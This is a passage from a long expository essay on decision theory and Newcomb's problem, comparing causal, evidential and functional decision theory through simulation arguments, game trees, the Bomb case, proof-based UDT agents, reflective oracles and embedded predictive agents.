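A predictor that copies people allows another argument for one-boxing, which uses only ordinary causation. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that a person could base the choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. He argues that to predict such people reliably, the predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. Someone thinking about the boxes then cannot be sure that she is not the copy. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

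Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace versions of this argument back to 2005 and work out its consequences. Suppose that the agent gives herself a one-half chance of being the simulation, that the simulation is accurate, and that she cares about what the real person wins. If she is the simulation, choosing one box gains the real person $1,000,000. If she is the real person, it loses $1,000. CDT then gives one-boxing an advantage of:

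½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

She should take one box as long as her chance of being the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

The one-half in this calculation is self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who or where one is that can remain even when one knows every other fact about the world. The agent may know every theorem, that exactly one person and one simulation are facing this choice, and that both run program A, and still not know which of them she is. An agent who was bad at arithmetic but understood the set-up would arrive at the same $499,500. So CDT and FDT can agree about the copier, but the agreement does not come from logical omniscience.

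Causal and functional decision theorists also still disagree about what the agent influences. Cooper and colleagues explain that a causal decision theorist in this position thinks she affects the act if she is the real agent and the prediction if she is the simulation, whereas a functional decision theorist thinks both depend on her choice. If the simulation is accurate, the advantage of taking one box is $999,000 under functional decision theory, twice the figure under causal decision theory. Neal attributes the doubling to the fact that two agents make the choice, each contributing $499,500 on average.

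The argument fails if the agent cares only about what happens to her. A simulation gets no money whatever it chooses, and the predictor will presumably switch it off, so only the case in which she is the real person matters:

| | Cares about the real person's winnings | Cares only about herself |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | one box, by $499,500 | two boxes, by $500 |
| EDT | one box, by $999,000 | one box, by $499,500 |
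| FDT | one box, by $999,000 | one box, by $499,500 |

A selfish causal decision theorist therefore disagrees with a selfish functional decision theorist even about the copier. Neal finds this kind of selfishness bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's, and someone who cared only about the "me" of this moment would have no reason to care about her own future either. This argument may persuade people to be less selfish, but decision theorists usually don't restrict what an agent can want.

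The June 2026 critic of FDT also makes the selfishness objection, and adds that he knows he is not the simulation because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. One commenter replied that if the agent can notice her consciousness and it influences what she does, a simulation without it would not predict her well. If it influences nothing, the simulation goes through the same reasoning and wrongly concludes that it is conscious. The critic must then hold, as some philosophers do, that a conscious person knows something that affects neither her reasoning nor her behaviour. Neal instead assumes that anything that works like a mind is conscious, but notes that someone who could rule out being an unconscious simulation should treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes.

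If the critic is right, a causal decision theorist goes back to taking both boxes. A functional decision theorist still takes only box B, because an unconscious copy computes the same function as she does from the same inputs. She would change her mind only if she had evidence of being real that the copy lacked and that could affect her choice. The copy would then be responding to a different input, so she could take both boxes and still find box B full.

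### How far the simulation argument extends

A predictor may simulate the agent only some of the time. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box at random. Its accuracy is 75%. Only the real agent faces the choice on heads, but on tails the simulation faces it too, and philosophers disagree about how the agent should divide her confidence between heads and tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at ½, which gives her a ¼ chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" assign equal probability to each of the three agents she might be, which gives her a ⅓ chance.

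Halfer: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250

Thirder: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Both take one box. The thirder's figure of $332,667 also matches what an outside observer would calculate. On average 1.5 agents make the choice, and 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000, which is the difference between a one-boxer's expected $750,000 and a two-boxer's expected $251,000.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody simulated her, provided it was certain to match her act. They prove that in a wide range of problems, suitable self-locating beliefs make CDT compatible with the policy that was best in advance by EDT's standards. This result requires the prediction to vary smoothly with the agent's probability of taking one box. If the prediction jumps at some probability, there are problems in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make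 CDT compatible with that policy.

The argument does not seem to apply to the gene scanner or the pollster. Neither a gene nor a census deliberates about boxes, so an agent who is deliberating has no reason to think she might be one. Choosing a policy in advance may not help a causal decision theorist either. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor read her DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after she was born.

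### Neal's case for CDT in every version

In an analysis published in August 2026, Neal argues that a real predictor would have to use either categories or a simulation, and concludes that CDT gives the right answer either way. He thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because philosophers have left the predictor's method vague.

Prediction by category needs no advanced technology. The predictor sorts people by facts such as height, birthplace, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then measures how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. It correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and the same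 share of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one box.

Neal argues that people should take both boxes against such a predictor by describing an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and fills every box if most people in the population would take one. A participant knows that 80% of people would make the same choice, but not which choice. If she thinks she is typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority, so an evidential decision theorist expects $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both. But everyone's box has the same contents, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. Neal thinks the same is true of the ordinary problem with categories, but is harder to see there because the causes that link a person's choice to her category are so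 numerous and obscure.

FDT mostly gives Neal's answer here. A functional decision theorist would take both boxes unless more than 30% of the population ran her decision function, in which case a different output would turn an 80% majority into a minority. Neal would take both even then, since none of those people's choices affects the others.

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating people's thoughts in detail, since a choice may depend on which memory happens to surface or whether a pencil breaks. Participants would then not know whether they were simulations, and CDT would recommend taking one box. If the predictor ran three imperfect simulations and went with the majority, Neal finds that participants should randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%. They would gain eight cents more on average than by always taking one box,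 since one simulation can take two boxes without changing the majority. He takes this to refute the idea that the agent and her simulations must be treated as one person who always makes one choice.

Neal's version of CDT thus recommends two boxes against the pollster and one box against the copier, as FDT does. The two theories differ over a predictor that reads the agent's program and proves what it will do without running it. Predicting a short program may not require simulating anyone's thoughts. Neal's argument is about human beings, whose choices he thinks nobody could predict so exactly without simulating them. It gives a causal decision theorist with a simple, known program no reason to think that she is inside the predictor's proof. FDT still recommends one box, because the proof is about the function she computes.

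### Predictions about situations that may never arise

In the cases so far, the predictor has foreseen what the agent will actually do. Armstrong distinguishes this from predicting what she would do in a situation that may not come about. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she would pay him once they reached town. The case of the bomb and the predictor's note also involves this second kind of prediction, as does Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

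Armstrong argues that a predictor of this kind is another player in a game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. People reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. They predict how the other player would respond to an unequal offer, and so never make it. Rejecting a bad offer costs the responder money, but a readiness to reject brings better offers. Armstrong thinks that FDT's strangest advice has the same explanation, and that the meaning of "rational" leaves open whether we should judge the policy or the single act that leaves the agent worse off.

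He illustrates this with an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay to get it back. Suppose the ransom is $100, the data are worth $10,000, and the extortionist predicts wrongly with probability e. A company that always refuses loses e × $10,000 on average, and one that always pays loses (1 − e) × $100. Refusing is the better policy if e is below about 1%. Once the data are encrypted, CDT recommends paying, because $100 is less than $10,000. Knowing more logic would not change either company's expected loss.

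Whether a functional decision theorist pays also depends on how the extortionist chooses his targets. If he studies how her company makes decisions, she refuses. If he attacks every firm in an industry where most firms pay, and too few of the other firms decide by the same function she does, her refusal would not have prevented the attack, so she pays the $100, as a causal decision theorist would.

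## Formal models in which logic is fully known

A company that never pays ransoms may do better than one that always pays, even though a company whose data are already encrypted does better by paying. Game theorists can show both facts in a single game tree that includes every relevant probability and payoff. Finding the best plan then takes only simple arithmetic, so we can use the tree to study the dispute over Newcomb's problem without logical uncertainty.

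### Game trees for one player

A game tree starts at a single point and branches until every path ends in a payoff. At some points chance selects the branch, and at others the player does. Points that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and her plan must give the same instruction at all of them. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, proposed such trees as a simple model of updateless decision theory (UDT). The solution is the plan with the highest expected utility at the start of the tree, just as UDT selects the policy that looks best given the agent's prior beliefs.

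The simplest example, the absent-minded driver, has no predictor. A driver has to take the second of two exits to get home. The exits look alike, and she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 4, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. If she cannot randomise, her best plan is to drive on, which yields 1. But when she reaches an exit, she may think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 she gets by driving on. If she acts on this reasoning, she always leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

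Slepnev lets her randomise at each exit. If she drives on with probability r, her plan is worth:

r × (1 − r) × 4 + r² × 1 = 4r − 3r²

The plan is worth the most, about 1.33, when r is ⅔. Even if the driver knows every theorem of mathematics, her plan and her later judgment conflict because she doesn't know where in the decision tree she is.

We can draw Newcomb's problem in the same way. The predictor's simulation chooses at one point and the real agent at another. Both points belong to one information set, so no plan can take one box in the simulation and both in reality. The plan to take one box is worth the usual $990,000, and the plan to take both is worth $11,000. A causal decision theorist who is sure that she is at the real point still takes both, because she treats the simulation's choice as settled.

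Commenting on cousin_it's trees, Garrabrant questioned whether an agent can randomise separately at each point. He imagined two identical agents who win only if one chooses A and the other B. They win half the time if each can toss its own coin, but always lose if both are deterministic programs with the same input. Garrabrant considered which description fits a real agent to be an empirical question, and said he did not know which fits him.

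### Transparent boxes

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. In the tree, the simulated agent always sees box B full. The real agent may see it full or empty, so her plan needs an instruction for each case.

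Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if box B is empty. If she takes one box when it is full, the predictor fills it unless it makes a mistake:

One box at a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If she takes both boxes when it is full, the predictor leaves it empty unless it makes a mistake:

Two boxes at a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

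(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Taking both boxes when B is empty gains $1,000 and does not influence the prediction, so the best plan is to do so (q = 1). A logically omniscient agent knows that her q is 1 if she knows that she follows the best plan. An agent with less logical knowledge may be unsure of q, but this hardly matters, because one-boxing when B is full is better by $979,010 if q is 1 and by $979,990 if q is 0.

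An agent who sees that the box is full can take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the larger sum. A functional decision theorist takes the smaller one, because she still counts the case in which a different output would have left the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares's expression for this case includes the observation that the box is full, but their calculation does not condition on it. If it did, taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more.

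Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing with transparent boxes by comparing it with Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver's help is worth $1,000,000 to the person in the desert, and paying him in town costs $1,000, so the payoffs match those in the transparent-box problem. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording causes the difference, since one story describes money in plain view and the other describes the rescue of a dying traveller. They also point out that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, for the same reason that she would rather not see her birth certificate before facing the pollster.

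According to Schwarz, they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. People with the one-boxing pattern do get richer, but a causal decision theorist can agree with that and still deny that it makes the single act of leaving $1,000 behind rational.

### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

This denial fits Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle behind the Bomb case in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of every payoff should take the highest one. It implies that she should take both transparent boxes when she sees that they are full, and pay $100 for the right box when she sees a bomb in the left one.

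Demski defends going left by comparing policies using the agent's prior beliefs and assuming that the simulation also sees a bomb. Suppose the agent values her life at $10,000,000 and the predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases.

| | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left, even if it contains a bomb | 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁷ | $10,000,000 |
| Right, if left contains a bomb | almost exactly $100 | $100 |

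The middle column favours going left, and the last column favours going right. Both columns are correct, and an agent who knew more mathematics would calculate the same figures.

MacAskill anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never certain of an empirical fact. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose. This seems right, since a one-in-a-million doubt about whether the bomb is real would lower the expected cost of going left only from $10,000,000 to $9,999,990.

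Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one and lost. The bet was still a good one, even though the gambler now knows the result. In a game tree, FDT recommends the strategy that is optimal for the whole tree, while CDT recommends one that is optimal from each point onward. Demski says that a version of FDT could accept Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who were already certain before the problem began. The agent in Bomb does not start out certain, because the predictor might err. If the predictor never erred, an agent who goes left on seeing a bomb could never see one.

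A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can point out, against the gambling comparison, that a gambler who has lost usually cannot take back the stake, whereas the agent in Bomb can still avoid the bomb by paying $100.

A smaller bet, suggested by a member of MIRI's staff, makes the same conflict easier to judge. A reliable predictor offers to toss a fair coin. If the agent calls it correctly, she wins $2, but only if the predictor expects that she would have paid after losing. If she calls it wrongly, she can pay $1 or back out. An agent who would pay can expect ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, and one who would back out can expect nothing. Once she has lost, however, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar. She loses with probability one half, so the conflict doesn't depend on an absurdly small number.

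### A theory of commitment

In a July 2026 proposal, the author accepts that FDT's advice is useful but denies that it concerns rational choice. The author asks readers to make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand, and calls the study of what this commitment covers "commitment theory". The author says this theory gives the same advice as FDT without implying that anyone can change the past or that burning to death is rational. The agent in Bomb takes the left box to keep her commitment, much as someone who resolved to get up early may do so even though she would now prefer to sleep.

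As the author says, whether people can keep such a commitment when their lives depend on it is an empirical question. The proposal also inherits a difficulty from CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should stop following CDT in future problems but keep following it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. If a predictor scans an agent on Friday and she makes her commitment on Saturday for purely causal reasons, the commitment can influence later predictions but not Friday's. FDT also covers the Friday prediction. The author replies that nobody has yet predicted real people closely enough for this to matter. That may be true of real people, but in Bomb the predictor is long dead, so a commitment made now can't influence the prediction.

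The author treats the choice between causal and evidential counterfactuals as a separate question, and in the end prefers another account because nobody can avoid the metaphysics. We can test whether the questions are separate by fixing the moment of judgment and comparing the two kinds of counterfactual. The table gives the policy an agent selects for what she will do, or is doing, when she sees a full box or a bomb, assuming that the simulation sees the same thing.

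| When she judges the options | Causal arrows only | Causal and logical arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | one box; left | one box; left |
| After the prediction, before she looks | two boxes; right | one box; left |
| After she looks, given what she sees | two boxes; right | two boxes; right |

The logical arrows make a difference only in the middle row. Before the prediction, the agent doesn't need them because her policy can influence the prediction by ordinary causation. After she has looked and taken the observation into account, they no longer matter because she is comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, or $100 with her life.

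In Bomb, even an agent who accepts logical arrows would therefore take the Right box if, like MacAskill, she judged the act after seeing what the boxes contain. The dispute over this case is mainly about when to judge an option.

Another way to make earlier and later judgments agree is to change how the agent learns. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small learning agent that keeps a record of value from possibilities it has ruled out. Suppose a plan is worth 6 if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails, for an expected value of 8. On seeing tails, an ordinary Bayesian agent revises this to 10. Before rescaling, the new agent adds ½ × 10 for tails to ½ × 6 for heads, so its total is still 8. It also represents some uncertainty without probabilities and chooses the policy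 with the best worst case. Aryal and colleagues found that it selects the strategy with the highest reward in Newcomb's problem. They presented the design as a way to cope with an environment too complex for the agent to model, but the update does not require the agent to be ignorant of logic.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

A game tree cannot easily represent uncertainty about logic. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin in the small bet with a distant digit of pi. The agent wins $2 if the digit is odd and owes $1 if it is even. Before she calculates the digit, she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and the policy of paying seems to be worth $0.50, as before.

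Suppose the digit is even. A logically omniscient agent knew this before the predictor approached her, so her prior gives winning zero probability. If she follows UDT, she refuses to pay, as a causal decision theorist would. But with an ordinary coin, she still pays after losing. Removing logical uncertainty therefore settles the dispute in the digit version but not in the coin version, as the weak form of the suggestion implies.

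cousin_it thinks that paying is probably right in the logical version, but that his trees lack the detail to show it. A commenter drew a tree with a probability of one half on each parity. Slepnev replied that one of the two branches contradicts mathematics, and that the diagram does not specify what would happen in that branch if someone calculated the digit by another method.

He also excludes Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before she chooses. A commenter observed that this has the same effect as making the boxes transparent. Logical omniscience can have this effect in the standard problem too. If the predictor is a deterministic program, and the agent knows the program and its input, she can deduce what is in box B. An evidential decision theorist then takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does with or without this knowledge.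 A functional decision theorist still takes only one, so the disagreement between causal and functional decision theory remains.

### Proofs and the chicken rule

Other models give a program unlimited power to find proofs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, developed an idea that he shared with Vladimir Nesov. The whole world is a program U, and the agent is a program A inside it. The agent has the source code of both. It also has an oracle that tells it whether a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves a given statement. It chooses in three steps:

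1. If the system proves that A does not take some act, take that act.
2. For each act, find a payoff such that the system proves "if A takes this act, U yields this payoff".
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". Without it, the agent could take both boxes because it had found a proof that it would. Since a provably false "if" clause implies anything, the system would also prove that taking one box yields $0, and the agent would then take both. Benson-Tilsen (2014) discusses such misleading proofs, or spurious counterfactuals, and describes the agents they can mislead as having "too much self-knowledge".

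With the chicken rule, the agent takes one box. In Slepnev's version of U, the predictor runs A. From the code of U alone, the system proves that A gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. If the system also proved a different payoff for one box, such as $42, the two payoffs would conflict, and the system would prove that A does not take one box. By step 1, A would then take one box, so the system would have proved something false. This cannot happen if the system proves only truths, so A finds only the $1,000,000 and $1,000 payoffs and takes one box.

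The same argument works in the twins' dilemma, where both players are A. The system proves that cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000, so A cooperates. A does not need to be told where its copy is. If the other program looks different but the system can prove that it always gives the same output as A, A can use that proof. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called games between different programs moderately difficult and games with unequal payoffs very difficult.

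This agent has unlimited proof-finding power, but it is not logically omniscient, because its formal system cannot prove which act it takes. Someone who trusts that system can work this out from outside it. In Slepnev's words, the oracle keeps "determinism" just "out of the formal system's reach". If the system contained every truth of arithmetic and computation, it would contain the truth that A does not take one of the two acts. Step 1 would then require A to take that act, which no agent could do.

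Like Soares and Fallenstein's search for proofs, the model requires a gap in the agent's knowledge, but only a small one. The agent may know any number of theorems about other programs, as long as its formal system does not settle which act the agent will take. If the system does settle this, the model yields no recommendation.

### Modal UDT and a predictor that looks for proofs

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate agents of this kind into provability logic, in which □ means "arithmetic proves that". The resulting theory, modal UDT, needs no chicken rule. The agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's search, which starts with the best outcome, and takes a default act if the search finds nothing. In a world that pays 10 for one act and 5 for any other, it immediately proves that the first act leads to 10 and takes that act. It also cooperates with an identical copy.

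Provability logic lets a computer calculate what such agents do, and researchers at MIRI wrote a program to do this. They ran it on a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills box B if and only if arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box. The program showed that modal UDT falls back on its default act in this version. The researchers had earlier derived a different answer on a whiteboard, and they found their mistake after running the program.

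The agent does badly here because arithmetic cannot prove that it takes one box. If arithmetic did prove this, it would also prove "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000", because the "if" clause would be provably false. The agent considers the best outcome first, so it would find this second proof and take both boxes, and arithmetic would have proved something false. Since there is no proof that the agent takes one box, the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes, and nothing if its default is to take one.

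FDT's defenders want an agent to take one box and find it full when the predictor reasons about the agent's program. Unlimited power to find proofs is not enough, because the predictor's choice depends on whether one-boxing is provable, and the agent can one-box even if no proof shows that it will.

Modal UDT does better when arithmetic proves that the outcome depends only on which act the agent takes. For each such problem, the researchers proved that adding some true axiom to arithmetic lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. The axiom lists what each act leads to. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is one of these problems, since any program that takes one box gets $1,000,000.

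A logically omniscient agent would already know this list and can read it as a set of truths about possible programs: those that take one box get $1,000,000, and those that take both get $1,000. She can use it to compute that one-boxing is the better choice without supposing that her own program gives an output it cannot give. A causal decision theorist could know the same list and still reject the comparison, objecting that she isn't one of those other programs and that the box in front of her has fixed contents.

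For any version of modal UDT, someone can design a problem of this kind that defeats it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example for FDT, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem unfair to FDT but have no general definition of fairness.

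### Reflective oracles and causal agents

A causal decision theorist can also have an oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes one that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A program could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. If a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle gives each answer half the time. Both outputs are then equally likely, and neither answer is wrong.

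Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to define agents who follow CDT. Each agent models its surroundings, including the other agents, as a program with access to the oracle. An agent can ask the oracle how likely the others are to do something, even though the others are asking the same about that agent. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it performs the act while the other agents' choices stay the same.

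Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. The agents do not need their own source of randomness, because both sides look equally good to them and the oracle's random answers break the tie.

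In the twins' dilemma, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Two causal agents with a reflective oracle therefore get $1,000 each, even if they are exact copies and can ask the oracle about each other. Slepnev's agents get $1,000,000 each. Both models remove the ordinary limits on computing, but the causal agents hold the copy's choice fixed, while Slepnev's agents derive it from their own. This is strong evidence against the strong form of the suggestion, although neither kind of agent is logically omniscient in the strictest sense. Slepnev's agents cannot prove what they will do, and the causal agents get random answers to some questions.

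*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to Bayesian players who have to learn. Their beliefs cover a large class of strategies, including the ones their opponents use. In an infinitely repeated game, such players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. For some of these strategies, this holds even if the players do not know the game at first. The strategies are limit-computable, which means a program could approximate them by revising its answers until they settle, without ever signaling that they had settled.

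Repetition also gives causal agents an ordinary reason to cooperate, since a player who defects in one round may face retaliation in later ones. A Nash equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore include cooperation. This reason does not bring CDT closer to FDT in a single game, where nobody can retaliate.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) used reflective oracles to reach a different result. Its model builds on co-author Hutter's AIXI, which predicts how its environment will respond to its acts. The new agents also predict their own acts. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents.

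An agent in the model conditions on its own acts because it has one set of beliefs about everything, including itself, so learning what it does can change what it expects of others. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to a universe in which it and another agent run the same program, and 0.3 to one in which the other agent tosses a fair coin. If its own act is no evidence about which universe it is in, it expects the other agent to match its choice with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85. Meulemans and colleagues call the connection between such agents a functional similarity. It may arise because the agents have a common origin, such as the same base model or the same genes, or because they have found similar solutions to similar problems.

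They also proved that such connections between an agent's policy and its environment follow from a preference for simple hypotheses. Their ideal agent starts with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the same parts for both. On this prior, an agent's policy therefore always carries some information about its environment.

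The agent evaluates acts by conditioning on them, so it follows EDT and cooperates with a copy of itself when it recognises the copy. It is uncertain which universe it inhabits and which program it runs, but the oracle removes the ordinary limits on computing, so its cooperation does not depend on an unfinished calculation. Cooperation does require the agent to give both acts nonzero probability.

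The general theorem about behaviour does not guarantee cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The theorem shows that agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities, but the theorem concerns the subjective kind. Agents who believe they are unlike each other can therefore be in a subjective embedded equilibrium and still defect.

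The theorem about simplicity also doesn't imply that similar agents will cooperate, because having some information about the other agent may not be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. By Lewis's formula, if the small prize is half as large as the big one, an agent should cooperate only if the probability that the other agent's choice matches its own is above 75%.

The new equilibria draw on Spohn's dependency equilibria. Spohn argued that cooperation should be rationally possible in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, and even more so under ideal conditions. He thus expected better reasoners to have more reason to cooperate. The causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues, by contrast, defect against a copy of themselves in a single game, however well they can predict what the copy will do.

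The models of embedded agents support one-boxing and cooperating with twins, but they do not support functional decision theory (FDT) in particular. An embedded agent that conditions on an act takes into account every correlation with the act that it has not already explained. In the smoking lesion problem, an embedded agent that cannot observe its own desires therefore does not smoke, whereas a functional decision theorist does.
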